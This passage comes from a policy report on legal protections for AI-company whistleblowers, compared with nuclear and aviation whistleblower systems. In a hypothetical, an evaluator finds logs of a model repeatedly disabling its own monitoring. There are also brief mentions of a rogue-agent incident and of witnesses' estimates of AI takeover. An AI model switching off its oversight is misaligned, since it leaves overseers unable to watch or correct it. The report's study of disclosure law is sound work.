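paddo argues that Hubinger's endorsement turned the resignation into a disclosure. This seems only partly right. Hubinger's 10% is a personal estimate, as paddo acknowledges. His remark about the lack of a plan does describe the company, but an investigator would still need to know which safeguards were behind schedule and whether Anthropic had promised otherwise.

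Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* made the same complaint about the "Right to Warn" letter when it appeared in 2024, objecting that the signatories accused OpenAI of recklessness without offering many details. The signatories could reply that they withheld details because of the confidentiality duties they were asking companies to relax.

David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, left the company a few weeks after Coxon's resignation. In an essay for *The Atlantic*, he wrote that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error", that this approach guarantees periodic failures, and that the failures were growing as systems became more capable. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he wanted AI labs to run like nuclear plants. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying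 the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), Robinson said he had led the writing of the safety reports that accompanied OpenAI's major launches. Someone in that job would be well placed to notice if a published report left out a bad result. But the example news outlets picked from his essay, the Hugging Face breach, was already public.

The researchers Joe Benton and Josh Engels also left their jobs in this period. They made a narrower point that matters more for reporting, that no federal law requires AI developers to disclose incidents. An employee who knows that her company has kept quiet about a rogue agent therefore usually can't report the silence as a federal violation. She has to look for a breach of California's reporting rules, which cover few incidents, or for a misleading statement to investors.

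### Congress

Coxon's warnings reached lawmakers faster than any formal complaint in this field has. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reports that within three days, dozens of members of Congress, most of them Democrats, had called for urgent action. Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session on AI, and Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, proposed a bipartisan select committee. *‘AI could kill all humans’* (BNN Bloomberg, 2026), a Reuters story, described the reaction as broader than the reaction to earlier warnings from OpenAI and Anthropic staff. By comparison, the SEC has taken no publicly known action on the 2024 complaint about OpenAI's contracts.

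Coxon's effect is harder to determine. Senator Ted Cruz responded by pointing to a bill on catastrophic risks that he was writing with John Thune, the Senate majority leader, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Thune had told Reuters in July that he had been working on the legislation "for quite a while". The Hugging Face breach had also alarmed many politicians before Coxon wrote anything.

Congressional leaders showed little urgency. The House had four days of business left before the November elections, and Solender found no sign that its Republican leaders planned a broad effort to regulate AI. Many Democrats talked about regulation as something to do in 2027. Solender describes no investigation of Anthropic or OpenAI, and Coxon had not given Congress a specific incident to investigate.

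### The New York City Council

The New York City Council heard from Coxon at a hearing on October 5. Chen (2026) reports in *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight* that Julie Menin, the council's speaker, had invited AI company staff to come forward "either on the record or confidentially". The hearing lasted ten hours and had 106 speakers, according to BetaNYC's *NYC Council hearing transcripts*.

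Coxon testified voluntarily, while Kokotajlo and Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher, testified remotely under subpoena. All three gave general warnings. In *'More likely than not that humanity loses control'* (Stan, 2026), Coxon says he expects humanity to lose control of AI on the current path, and Turner puts the chance of an AI takeover at "roughly one in three".

They also made some checkable claims. Coxon said that AI now writes most of the code at these companies and that staff no longer check it very carefully. An official with access to a company's records could find out how many code changes went into use without a human reading them. If the company had promised human review in its safety framework, the answer might reveal a violation of SB 53. Coxon's statement did not itself reveal one, since it named no system or date.

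Turner's evidence was the most specific. He said he had tried to stop Google's deal with the Pentagon by sending Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, 25 pages of contract terms and oversight measures. He said Google signed while senior policy staff were still reviewing them. Emails and the date on the contract could confirm or refute this without revealing anything about how a model works. But signing a contract before an internal review is finished is not normally illegal. A city council also has no authority over the Defense Department, so a congressional committee would be a better recipient.

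ABC News' *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026) reports that Menin asked the companies' representatives to quantify the risk in the worst case. Morgan Dwyer of OpenAI said she didn't know, and that a 1% chance of catastrophe would be as unacceptable as a 20% chance. Menin called the answer "flippant at best". OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had agreed to attend only after Menin's office warned them they could face subpoenas. SpaceXAI received a subpoena but did not attend, and Menin planned to go to court.

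The council was considering ten AI bills. One, which Menin sponsored, would give whistleblowers part of any fine that an AI company paid after they reported a violation. Coxon's posts would not have qualified for a reward because they did not identify a broken rule.

### Speaking to the press or the public

American law gives private employees little protection when they speak publicly. The First Amendment restrains the government, and a private company can usually fire someone for an interview or a post. SB 53 and section 1102.5 do not cover disclosures to journalists. Sarbanes-Oxley doesn't either, according to the federal appeals court that covers California. In *Tides v. Boeing* (2011), two Boeing auditors who had lost their jobs for talking to a newspaper argued that its stories might prompt Congress or law enforcement to act. The court answered that the statute lists who may receive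 a report, and the press is not on the list. (The EU's Whistleblower Directive, by contrast, protects public disclosures in some emergencies.)

There are a few exceptions. Federal labour law protects employees who act together over their working conditions, including, in some cases, by talking to a reporter. But it excludes supervisors, and it may not cover a warning about human extinction, which mainly concerns the public rather than working conditions. California forbids employers to control their employees' political activities, and the state's Supreme Court has interpreted these to include promoting a cause. An engineer fired for publicly supporting a pause on AI might have a claim under that rule, but her employer would probably say that it fired her for revealing confidential information.

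Anthropic could not fire Coxon after he resigned, but he still had a duty of confidentiality. Like Kokotajlo, he could give his opinions but could not safely publish internal test results. Hubinger and Marks took a different risk because they still worked at Anthropic when they supported Coxon. They could presumably see that Anthropic was unlikely to punish opinions so close to its chief executive's. Staff at other companies may not be able to count on that.

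### Testifying to a legislature

A witness at a hearing has more protection than someone who says the same thing on X, though how much depends on where she works and what she says.

New York's section 740 protects a worker who testifies before a public body, such as an elected city council, at a hearing into her employer's practices. As with other reports under section 740, the testimony can concern a danger that breaks no law, but she does not have to tell a supervisor first. California's section 1102.5 also covers testimony at public hearings, but only about violations of law. SB 53 does not mention legislatures, so a safety evaluator in California who told the New York City Council about a danger that breaks no law would have no clear protection.

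It is a federal crime to use threats to influence someone's testimony to Congress. But no general federal statute lets a private employee sue if her company fires her for testifying. She needs a narrower law, such as Sarbanes-Oxley if she works for a listed company and her testimony concerns fraud.

A subpoena can help protect a witness who has signed a confidentiality agreement. Many of these agreements allow disclosures that the law compels, and a court is unlikely to punish someone for answering a question she had a legal duty to answer, so some witnesses ask for a subpoena. The protection is less certain when a city issues the subpoena and the witness lives in another state, because the city may have no power to enforce it there. A subpoena also doesn't excuse revealing secrets that nobody asked about.

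Testimony in an open hearing is public, so a witness with sensitive test results should ask for a closed session or a private meeting. Even then, New York's public records law applies to the City Council, but not to Congress. The law has exemptions for trade secrets and personal privacy.

### Critics of the warnings

Some politicians thought Coxon and his colleagues were simply frightening people. President Trump has dismissed fears about AI as a "hoax". A senior House Democrat, speaking anonymously to Solender, said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong", and added that people who make extreme predictions usually damage their own credibility.

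Senator Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, cited Coxon and Hubinger in an October 5 letter accusing Amodei of an "alarmist approach". His main question, quoted in Stan (2026), *‘Panic-inducing’*, was how Anthropic could ask Americans to invest their savings in a product while warning that it might kill them. He also complained that such comments do not explain how AI can defend people against the same threats. Both points are fair to raise with a company that is selling shares, but they have little bearing on whether Coxon was right.

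Forlini (2026) objected instead that Coxon had left the public anxious without telling people what to do. Coxon had suggested that governments impose a temporary ban, but an ordinary reader could do little about that beyond writing to a politician.

General warnings are easy to call alarmist because they contain little that anyone can verify. For example, a critic can ask for records to check a claim that a company skipped a test, but can't check a 10% chance of extinction that way.

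### Evidence that an employee cannot post

Suppose an evaluator at a frontier developer has logs showing that a model repeatedly switched off its own monitoring, and her company has told the state that the monitoring works. If she posts the logs, her company can fire and sue her, and other people may learn how to defeat the same safeguards. If she posts only that models are becoming hard to monitor, she probably reveals no secret, but none of her readers has to investigate, and the company can reply that its safeguards are strong.

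She would do better to send the logs in confidence to California's Attorney General. The trade-secret immunity should cover her because she suspects a violation of SB 53. She could still speak publicly later, in general terms, if nothing happened. Speaking publicly first would be riskier, because her managers would readily suspect her when an official asked the company for those logs.

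## Nuclear power workers and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses America's civilian nuclear plants, writes their safety rules and can shut them down. It also receives workers' safety concerns, which it calls allegations. A nuclear worker has one obvious place to report, and the plant must post the NRC's contact details where workers will see them. An employee of an AI developer has to choose among several federal offices that don't have to reply.

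### One concern, from the notice to the reply

Suppose a technician at a reactor discovers that a colleague signed off on a backup cooling pump test that nobody ran. He passes NRC Form 3, a notice that plants must display, on his way to work each day. In announcing the latest version, the NRC (2025) explains that the form covers how to report violations "or other safety concerns" directly to the agency. The form lists the NRC's regional offices, a safety hotline and an email address.

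In a brochure, the NRC encourages workers to tell their employer first if possible, because the company can usually fix a problem fastest. But workers can report to any NRC employee at any time. The easiest to find is often a resident inspector, who has an office at the plant and whom workers may already know.

The inspector passes the technician's concern to an allegation coordinator. A panel of NRC managers and specialists normally meets within 30 days to decide how to handle it, and the agency writes to the technician to confirm that it has understood the concern. Inspectors can check whether the pump works, and the NRC's Office of Investigations looks into whether somebody deliberately falsified the record.

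The NRC can also ask the company to investigate and report back. Before asking, its staff consider whether the technician objects, whether the request would reveal who he is, and whether the managers he accuses would be investigating themselves. They then assess the company's answer and, if it is unconvincing, can inspect the plant. Finally, the NRC writes to the technician with its conclusions.

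The NRC tries to keep a worker's name from the company but does not promise complete secrecy. It may have to disclose the name in a safety emergency or under a court order. If the worker also complains of retaliation, investigators can hardly ask the company why it fired him without naming him. He can report anonymously, but then he won't get a reply, and the NRC can't ask him for missing details. In 2024, the NRC received an anonymous complaint about the working atmosphere at the Quad Cities plant in Illinois that was too vague to evaluate.

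Workers can report dangers even when no one has broken a rule. The NRC defines an allegation as an unproven claim of "impropriety or inadequacy" in an activity it regulates, so the technician could also report that the pump passed its test but is too weak for an emergency. The NRC refers some concerns to state governments, which in 39 states regulate many users of radioactive material, such as hospitals.

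### How many concerns the NRC confirms

The NRC received 261 allegations in 2024 and 268 in 2023, according to its *Allegation Program Annual Trends Report Calendar Year 2024*. Each allegation typically contained one to three concerns. The agency substantiated 18% of reactor concerns in 2024, the lowest share in a five-year range of 18% to 26%. It substantiated 39% of concerns about fuel factories and other users of nuclear material, though some of those concerns were still open.

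Some of the unconfirmed concerns may have been true but impossible to prove. Workers also report things they are unsure about, and a safety regulator should want them to. If a government office for AI reports confirmed a similar share of reports, it would need enough technical staff to check about five for each one it confirmed.

Companies also report themselves to the NRC. They submitted 48% of the 2024 concerns about "wrongdoing", meaning deliberate or careless violations. A company that depends on its licence has a strong reason to tell the NRC about a falsified record before an inspector finds it.

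The programme has done less for workers who say their employer punished them. Only 41% of the 2024 complaints about retaliation at reactors contained enough facts for the NRC to pursue them. By the end of April 2025, the NRC had not substantiated any of that year's complaints, although most of those that warranted investigation were still open. It offered mediation in 18 cases, and both sides accepted in eight.

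The NRC also uses allegations to spot workplaces where people have become afraid to speak up. In 2024 it received 20 allegations from workers and anonymous sources about the St. Lucie plant in Florida, up from four the year before, while the median for operating sites was three. An inspection team interviewed 12 people outside the operations department and concluded that they felt free to raise concerns, although most were hesitant to use the company's employee concerns programme. But when the NRC interviewed about 75 people in operations, it found that most operators were unwilling to take nuclear safety concerns to their bosses because of how senior managers had behaved.

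Inspectors returned in December 2024 and March 2025, and found no new problems on the second visit. The NRC's *Reactor Allegations by CY Received*, which counts allegations from all outside sources, lists 21 about St. Lucie in 2024, three in 2025 and two in the first half of 2026. The fall probably reflects some improvement, though allegations would also fall if staff had given up on reporting.

### Section 211

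The NRC can fine a company for retaliating against a worker, but it cannot order the company to give the worker their job back. A worker who wants to be reinstated has to use section 211 of the Energy Reorganization Act, which the Department of Labor enforces.

Section 211, as reproduced in OSHA's *Energy Reorganization Act (ERA)*, covers companies that hold or apply for a nuclear licence, along with their contractors and subcontractors. It also covers the NRC, the Department of Energy and many of the Department's contractors. It protects employees whatever their job, so it would protect the nuclear equivalent of the billing engineer whom California's SB 53 leaves out. Because it covers contractors, it would also protect an employee of an outside testing firm hired by a plant.

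The section protects workers who tell their employer about a suspected violation of nuclear safety law, or who refuse to take part in one after pointing it out. It also protects workers who testify to Congress or help carry out the nuclear safety laws in other ways, such as by reporting to the NRC. The Department of Labor's *Legislative History of the Energy Reorganization Act, 42 U.S.C. § 5851* (1992) records that Congress made the protection for internal complaints explicit in 1992.

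Section 211 does not use the words "substantial and specific danger", but the Labor Department and the courts have interpreted it to protect workers who raise specific safety concerns, even if they don't name a rule. In 1995, for example, a federal appeals court upheld protection for a carpenter who had questioned his foreman's instructions about contaminated tools. A vague complaint that the plant feels unsafe might not be protected.

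A retaliation claim works as follows:

1. The worker has 180 days to complain to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the part of the Labor Department that handles these cases. Before 1992, he had only 30.
2. OSHA investigates. The statute gives the department 30 days for this, but investigations often take longer.
3. Either side can object to OSHA's findings within 30 days and get a new hearing before an administrative law judge, who hears witnesses and is not bound by what OSHA decided.
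4. If the judge recommends reinstatement, the department must order the company to take the worker back while it reaches a final decision.
5. The losing side can appeal to a review board in the department and then to a federal appeals court.

If the department has not issued a final order within a year, the worker can start again in a federal trial court, unless he caused the delay in bad faith (OSHA, *District court jurisdiction of retaliation complaints under the Energy Reorganization Act*).

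The worker has to meet the same contributing-factor test as Trevor Murray did against UBS. A worker who wins can get their job back, lost pay, compensation for other harm and their legal costs. Aviation workers use a similar procedure.

### What happens to complaints at the Labor Department

The table combines OSHA's published figures for fiscal years 2018 to 2023. "Moved to court" means the worker left the department's process for a federal court, as some statutes allow. The percentages are rounded.

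| Workers or subject | Cases | OSHA found for worker | Settled | Dismissed | Withdrawn | Moved to court |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear (section 211) | 159 | 1% | 27% | 57% | 11% | 4% |
| Corporate fraud (Sarbanes-Oxley) | 803 | 1% | 19% | 58% | 10% | 11% |
| Aviation | 484 | 3% | 17% | 68% | 12% | 0% |
| Railways | 1,318 | 2% | 13% | 68% | 9% | 9% |
| Trucking | 1,946 | 1% | 22% | 63% | 10% | 3% |
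| General workplace safety | 12,957 | 1% | 27% | 54% | 19% | 0% |
| All statutes | 19,003 | 1% | 24% | 57% | 16% | 2% |

OSHA found in favour of only two nuclear workers in six years. Another 43 settled, which OSHA also counts as a positive outcome, so 28% of cases had one. The figures do not show what the settlements were worth, which could range from reinstatement with full back pay to a small payment to avoid legal costs.

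The 1% figure makes the system look worse than it is. Companies have good reason to settle the strongest claims before OSHA rules on them. Some dismissed complaints arrived too late or concerned an employer that the statute does not cover, and workers with better claims could still ask a judge for a hearing. Murray first filed his complaint with the Labor Department, and a case like his would appear in the table as "moved to court", even though a jury later decided in his favour.

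The table also doesn't measure how often companies retaliate, because many workers never complain. It doesn't measure how often whistleblowers are right about safety either. For example, if the technician had been stealing tools, the company might prove that it would have fired him anyway, and OSHA would then dismiss his complaint even if the pump was broken.

But a worker who reports a danger cannot count on OSHA to rule in his favor. More than half of those who complained got nothing at this stage, and could continue only by paying for a lawyer, finding one willing to wait for payment, or representing themselves.

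OSHA's whistleblower programme also has fewer people to handle these cases. It had 145 staff in 2023 and has funding for 114 in 2026, according to OSHA's budget request for fiscal 2027. In 2025, it opened 3,352 cases, and its pending investigations were on average 151 days old, down from about 185 the year before.

The request proposes moving whistleblower cases, including nuclear ones, from OSHA to a new Office of Civil Rights in the Labor Department. OSHA would keep only workplace safety cases and would lose 38 whistleblower positions. The law firm Conn Maciel Carey notes in *Proposed Changes to DOL's Administration of Whistleblower Protections* that the department had not explained how the new office would handle investigations. A specialist office might be faster, but nuclear workers' claims would make up a tiny part of its work, as they do at OSHA.

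### George Galatis and the Millstone plant

Nuclear workers had a regulator, resident inspectors and a whistleblower law in the 1990s, but the system still failed at Millstone, a three-reactor plant on the Connecticut coast.

To refuel a reactor, staff shut it down and move used fuel into a deep pool of water. The fuel is hottest just after the shutdown, so moving it early puts more strain on the pool's cooling system, but it also shortens the shutdown, during which the plant earns nothing from the reactor. Millstone 1's safety analysis, the document that described how the plant would operate safely, assumed that staff would wait 250 hours before starting to move the whole core, or 150 hours if they moved only part of it.

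The NRC's enforcement letter *EA-96-151* (1999) identifies ten refuellings between 1974 and 1991 in which the company began moving the whole core too soon. In seven of them, it waited less than 150 hours.

George Galatis, a senior engineer at the plant's owner, Northeast Utilities, raised the problem inside the company in 1992. The company reported it to the NRC in October 1993 but left out the dates of the early transfers. In April 1994, the NRC recorded a minor violation and imposed no penalty. It later wrote that it would have acted more strongly if it had known the full extent of the problem. NRC investigators opened a case in May 1994 and took almost two years to finish it.

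In August 1995, Galatis and a citizens' group called We the People petitioned the NRC to deny the company's latest request about refuelling. They alleged that the company had knowingly violated its licence for about 20 years and had used false statements to get the agency to approve changes (NRC, 1996).

The NRC's inspector general then examined how the agency had missed the problem. NRC chair Shirley Jackson described his findings in a letter to Senator Joseph Lieberman (NRC, 1995). Regional staff knew that Millstone 1 routinely moved its whole core but did not realise that this was inconsistent with the normal procedure in the safety analysis. Headquarters staff had passed up opportunities to look into it. The inspector general found no evidence that NRC staff had conspired with the company to cover anything up.

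The NRC had staff at the plant who could have seen the problem, but unlike Galatis, they did not know the plant's documents well enough to recognise it.

Millstone 1 shut down for refuelling in November 1995, and the other two reactors had also stopped by the end of March 1996. That month, *Time* magazine put Galatis's story on its cover. The NRC then placed Millstone in a category of plants that needed the commissioners' permission to restart, according to an NRC staff paper (1997).

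### The order for independent oversight

In October 1996, the NRC made the treatment of whistleblowers a condition of restarting any of Millstone's three reactors. The order, *EA-96-439* (1996), cites the company's own reviews, which had repeatedly found since 1991 that managers tended to punish employees for raising safety concerns. The NRC had been receiving an average of 42 allegations a year about the plant, which it took as a sign that the company's internal programme did not work.

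The company had to write a plan for handling concerns and protecting the people who raised them. It also had to hire an independent organisation to oversee the plan, on these terms:

- The NRC had to approve the organisation, and none of its members could have had direct involvement in the activities they would oversee.
- It had unrestricted access to the site, could investigate harassment complaints, and surveyed employees.
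- It reported to the company and the NRC at the same time, at least every three months, so the company could not edit its findings first.
- The company had to respond to every recommendation.
- The oversight continued until the NRC was satisfied that the company had fixed the problems.

If an employee brought a safety concern to the overseers but did not want to take it to the company or the NRC, the overseers had to send it to the NRC themselves. They had to protect the employee's identity from people who did not need to know it, but they could not withhold it from the NRC.

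METR and Redwood Research were in a much weaker position when they examined OpenAI's records of the Hugging Face breach. They needed OpenAI's permission, and no regulator could keep OpenAI's models offline until the company acted on their findings.

In May 1998, the commissioners decided that the company had improved enough for Millstone 3 to restart, provided that the outside oversight of employee concerns continued, according to the transcript of a June 1998 NRC meeting. Millstone 3 restarted that summer and Millstone 2 in 1999, but Millstone 1 never reopened.

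The NRC also fined the company $2.1 million in December 1997, far less than the long shutdown cost it. The fine was partly for failing to keep the plant in the condition its design and licence required, and for not correcting known problems promptly.

The fine did not cover the early fuel transfers. The NRC cited the company for them in 1999 but imposed no further penalty, partly because most of the violations were more than five years old. It found "careless disregard" of NRC requirements, which the agency's policy treats as wilful. But it also found that the pool had never exceeded its temperature limit, and that routinely moving the whole core, which the NRC encouraged as a way of reducing other risks, was not a violation in itself.

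Galatis had found a real violation, but it had caused no harm, and some of the public alarm was about a practice the NRC allowed. His report also helped people outside Connecticut. When the NRC reviewed refuelling at other plants, it found that nine sites with fifteen reactors had to change their practices or their licensing documents.

### How AI developers differ

Smulison's *The Future of AI Regulation*, an article for the National Whistleblower Center, says that AI employees lack the clear legal protection that nuclear and aviation workers have. The centre has a stake in this claim because it is campaigning for a federal AI whistleblower law, but the claim is correct. At Millstone, though, the company eventually changed because the NRC had power over its licence. A whistleblower law alone would not give anyone that power over an AI developer.

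David Robinson, who left OpenAI's safety team in 2026, wanted AI labs to run like nuclear plants. In both industries, insiders can spot dangers that outsiders miss, and managers face pressure to save time. The OpenAI executives who reportedly said that tests had to move fast had much the same incentive as nuclear plant managers who wanted to shorten refuelling.

A plant's safety analysis also resembles the safety framework that SB 53 requires. Companies write both documents, and employees can report a company for breaking the obligations its document creates. But the NRC reviews the safety analysis and must approve changes that raise new safety questions, while a frontier developer can weaken its framework without California's approval.

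The safety analysis also contained a number that anyone could check, 250 hours. Officials compared it with the plant's records and did not have to settle how hot a pool should get. An AI evaluator who reports that a model helps people make biological weapons may have no such number, because experts still disagree about how to measure that help and how much is too much.

The NRC also has many people who can check a claim. Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report* reports that the agency oversees 95 reactors and spends thousands of hours on routine inspections of each. The closest American equivalent for AI is the Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISSI (formerly CAISI), which has a small budget and tests models only by agreement.

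A process like the NRC's may also be too slow for AI. Galatis's concern took more than three years to get the NRC's full attention, and a frontier developer can release several new models in that time. Officials can shut down a reactor while they investigate, but they can't shut down a model whose weights are already public.

Some parts of the nuclear system would be much easier to copy than licences and resident inspectors. A government could require every frontier developer to display the contact details of one named office, and require that office to answer each report in writing. SB 53 already requires developers to tell safety staff about their rights, but it does not give people who call the Attorney General's hotline a right to be told what the office found.

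## Aviation workers, confidential reports and the Boeing cases

Nuclear workers send all their safety concerns to the NRC, but aviation workers have two systems. A pilot who makes a mistake can describe it in confidence to NASA, which removes the names and shares the lesson. A mechanic whose boss orders him to break a rule can report it to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates civil aviation, and the AIR21 statute protects him from retaliation.

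### The near miss before TWA Flight 514

On December 1, 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain in Virginia on its way to Dulles Airport, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same instruction and narrowly missed the mountain. Those pilots told their company, but NASA (2021) notes that there was no system for sharing the information with other airlines.

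The FAA set up a reporting programme in 1975. It soon turned to NASA because it recognised that pilots would be reluctant to trust a system run by the agency that could punish them, according to *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, an article from AOPA, an association of pilots and aircraft owners. NASA opened the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) in April 1976, and the FAA pays for it.

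### How NASA handles a report

Take a co-pilot who mishears an altitude and climbs 1,000 feet too high before a controller corrects her. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* and FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) describe what happens if she reports it:

1. She fills in a form, online or on paper. One strip of the form carries her name and contact details.
2. Two analysts read the report within five working days. The analysts are experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics, and may phone her to clarify something.
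3. If the report reveals a hazard, NASA sends an alert, without names, to an organisation that can fix it.
4. NASA deletes anything that could identify her or anybody else in the report. It stamps the strip with the date and returns it to her as proof that she filed, without keeping a copy.
5. Analysts put the most useful reports into a public database, and NASA destroys the originals.

The FAA promises not to ask NASA for reporters' names, and wrote in 2021 that nobody had breached the system's confidentiality under NASA's management.

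NASA had received more than 2.3 million reports and issued over 8,150 alerts by April 2026, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). It generally receives more than 10,000 reports a month, but it received 8,846 in February 2026. Airline and air taxi pilots sent just over half of those, and mechanics sent 260. NASA issued 36 alerts that month, or about one for every 250 reports.

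In 2023, for example, NASA warned Los Angeles International Airport about confusing markings near a runway. The airport replied that the area met official standards but the markings could be hard to see in bad weather. It promised to enlarge a painted "X" and move it closer to the runway edge, so pilots would not mistake the pavement for part of the active airfield. Another alert that year led the FAA to discover that two of its charts showed different directions for aircraft to circle while waiting near a navigation beacon.

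These hazards came to light without a crash and without anyone having to take the blame. But the airport and the FAA chose to act, and NASA could not have forced them to. NASA also does not verify the reports, and because reporting is voluntary, the totals do not show how often a type of mistake happens.

### Immunity and its exceptions

The co-pilot broke an FAA rule when she climbed too high, so the FAA could normally fine her or suspend her licence. Filing with NASA protects her from both penalties if she meets four conditions:

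- She broke the rule by accident.
- The incident did not involve a crime or an accident, or show that she was unqualified or incompetent.
- The FAA has not found her in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
- She can prove that she filed within 10 days of the violation, or of when she knew or should have known about it.

The FAA can still record that she committed a violation. A binding regulation stops it from using her NASA report against her, but it can use other evidence, such as the controller's account or radar data. If it does, she could use the strip that NASA returned to her to keep her licence.

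NASA does not keep names confidential in reports of crimes or accidents. It leaves the names in and sends reports of crimes to the Justice Department and the FAA, and reports of accidents to the FAA and the National Transportation Safety Board.

These rules make ASRS a poor place to report misconduct. Suppose a mechanic reports that his boss told him to sign for an inspection that nobody did. Falsifying such a record can be a crime, so NASA may forward his report with his name on it. If NASA decides that the report describes no crime, it will delete both his name and his boss's. Other mechanics could learn from the report that such pressure exists, but nobody could use it to investigate the boss. The waiver of penalties binds only the FAA, so it would not stop the airline from firing him if it worked out that he wrote the report.

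### AIR21

The mechanic would do better to use AIR21 (the Wendell H. Ford Aviation Investment and Reform Act for the 21st Century), a law from 2000. It protects workers who tell their employer or the federal government about suspected violations of FAA rules or other federal aviation safety laws. It does not mention dangers that break no rule. That matters less in aviation than in AI, because the FAA regulates parts, inspections and paperwork in such detail that a dangerous shortcut usually breaks some rule.

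The U.S. Code's *Protection of employees providing air safety information* (2001) applied only to airlines and their contractors. A manufacturer's employee therefore had to argue that the manufacturer counted as an airline's contractor. The Department of Labor describes a case in which its agency OSHA, which handles retaliation complaints, dismissed a worker's complaint about an aircraft tested in Kansas because the company was not an airline. He had to argue before a judge that the company was an airline's contractor.

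Congress rewrote this part of the law in December 2020, after two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people. The current text, in OSHA's *Wendell H. Ford Aviation Investment and Reform Act for the 21st Century*, covers airlines, companies that hold an FAA certificate to design or build aircraft, and the contractors and suppliers of both. It does not protect an employee who deliberately breaks a safety rule without an instruction from the company.

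The FAA investigates whether the company broke a safety rule, and OSHA investigates whether it punished the worker. The FAA's *How to File an AIR21 Whistleblower Complaint* explains that the FAA does not tell the company who he is or that a whistleblower prompted the inspection, while OSHA has to name him to investigate. He cannot file an AIR21 complaint anonymously with either agency, but the FAA has a separate hotline for anonymous reports.

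An aviation worker has 90 days to complain to OSHA, half as long as a nuclear worker, and then follows much the same procedure. But unlike the nuclear law, AIR21 does not let him move a delayed case to a federal trial court, so he has to stay in the Labor Department's process however long it takes.

### John Barnett

John Barnett worked for Boeing for 32 years. In November 2010, he became a quality manager at its new factory in North Charleston, South Carolina, which assembles the 787 Dreamliner. Barnett's *First Amended Complaint*, from 2021, alleges that managers pressed him to keep defects out of the written record so that production could stay on schedule. His allegations were specific:

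- Boeing let mechanics approve their own work under a programme the FAA had not authorised.
- Fasteners under the cabin floor shed titanium slivers up to three inches long onto wiring, and managers refused to pay for a clean-up.
- In a test of 300 emergency oxygen bottles for passengers, 75 failed to fire.
- Managers wanted to close the records of missing defective parts without looking for the parts, which could have ended up on aircraft.

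He said Boeing responded by marking down his performance, moving him to a storage area for defective parts and blocking his transfers to other jobs. On January 16, 2017, he filed an AIR21 complaint with OSHA, and three days later he sent a safety complaint to the FAA. He retired on March 1, a decade earlier than he had planned, and argued that Boeing had in effect forced him out.

The FAA answered in about two months. In a memo dated March 21, 2017, it concluded that factory staff had not followed approved procedures for tracking defective parts, and at least 53 parts were lost. *Preliminary Information from the Subcommittee’s Inquiry into Boeing’s Safety and Quality Practices* (2024), by the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, quotes the memo.

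The retaliation complaint took much longer. AIR21 gives OSHA 60 days to investigate, but OSHA did not decide until 2020, when it found that Boeing had not violated Barnett's rights. He took the case to an administrative law judge. Boeing asked the judge to dismiss it, but the judge let it continue because Barnett's allegations, if true, would amount to a hostile workplace. The judge did not decide at that stage whether they were true.

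Lawyers questioned Barnett under oath for two days in March 2024, more than seven years after he first complained. He died by suicide on the morning he was due to be questioned for a third day. His case had still not reached a hearing. Whistleblower Network News reported that advocates blamed such delays partly on understaffing and a lack of resources.

Boeing disputed both Barnett's safety claims and his account of how it treated him. In *The Boeing whistleblower testified for 12 hours before his suicide* (Tully, 2024), the company says it had reviewed and addressed the problems he raised and that its engineers had found no effect on safety. Its lawyers produced an email in which a manager thanked him for his work on the slivers, although he said he had been taken off that problem. They also produced a review that praised his knowledge but told him to learn to work in "gray areas" while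 complying with procedures. Barnett understood "gray areas" to mean breaking the rules.

Some of his claims held up. Tully reports that FAA auditors found slivers in all ten aircraft they examined, though Boeing maintained that these were not dangerous. Boeing also acknowledged that some oxygen cylinders did not work and said it had fixed the problem.

His family sued Boeing in March 2025, arguing that the company's conduct had caused his death. Boeing denied this. In September, it agreed to pay at least $50,000 for the wrongful death claim, including $20,000 for legal fees and costs, according to Claims Journal (2025). A confidential settlement also ended the AIR21 case, so no judge will decide whether Boeing retaliated against him.

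### Sam Salehpour

Sam Salehpour, a quality engineer at Boeing, told a Senate subcommittee in April 2024 that the company was taking shortcuts when joining sections of the 787's body. Boeing's specification required workers to fill any gap wider than five thousandths of an inch with a thin spacer called a shim. Workers were supposed to press the parts together only lightly while measuring the gap. In *Written Testimony of Sam Salehpour* (2024), he says Boeing used far more force, which can make a gap look smaller than it is and put lasting stress on the joint.

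He said internal data on 28 aircraft showed that up to 98.7% of the gaps above the limit in certain sections had no shim. He also described a Boeing researcher's presentation suggesting that such errors could cut the number of flights an aircraft could safely make from 53,400 to 11,800. Boeing called his claims about the 787 inaccurate and stood by its testing.

Salehpour said Boeing told him and his colleagues that tests had shown the extra force was safe, but refused to give them the data to check. His manager cancelled meetings he had arranged with specialists, and in 2022 the company moved him to the 777 against his will. He testified that a supervisor later told him, referring to people from other groups, "I would have killed anyone who said what you said." He reported this inside the company but said that nothing came of it.

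Since the 2020 amendment, AIR21 clearly covers a Boeing engineer like Salehpour. His testimony was probably protected too, since the law covers information given to the "Federal Government", which should include Congress. But the protection did not get him the test data. The FAA can demand data from Boeing, but it would then be relying on tests that Boeing designed and ran.

### When the regulator relies on the company

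The FAA has never had enough engineers to check every part of every new aircraft, so it authorises some of Boeing's employees to do many of the checks on its behalf. These employees understand the aircraft well, but Boeing pays them. In 2020, a House committee investigating the 737 MAX found that some of them had known about problems and not told the FAA.

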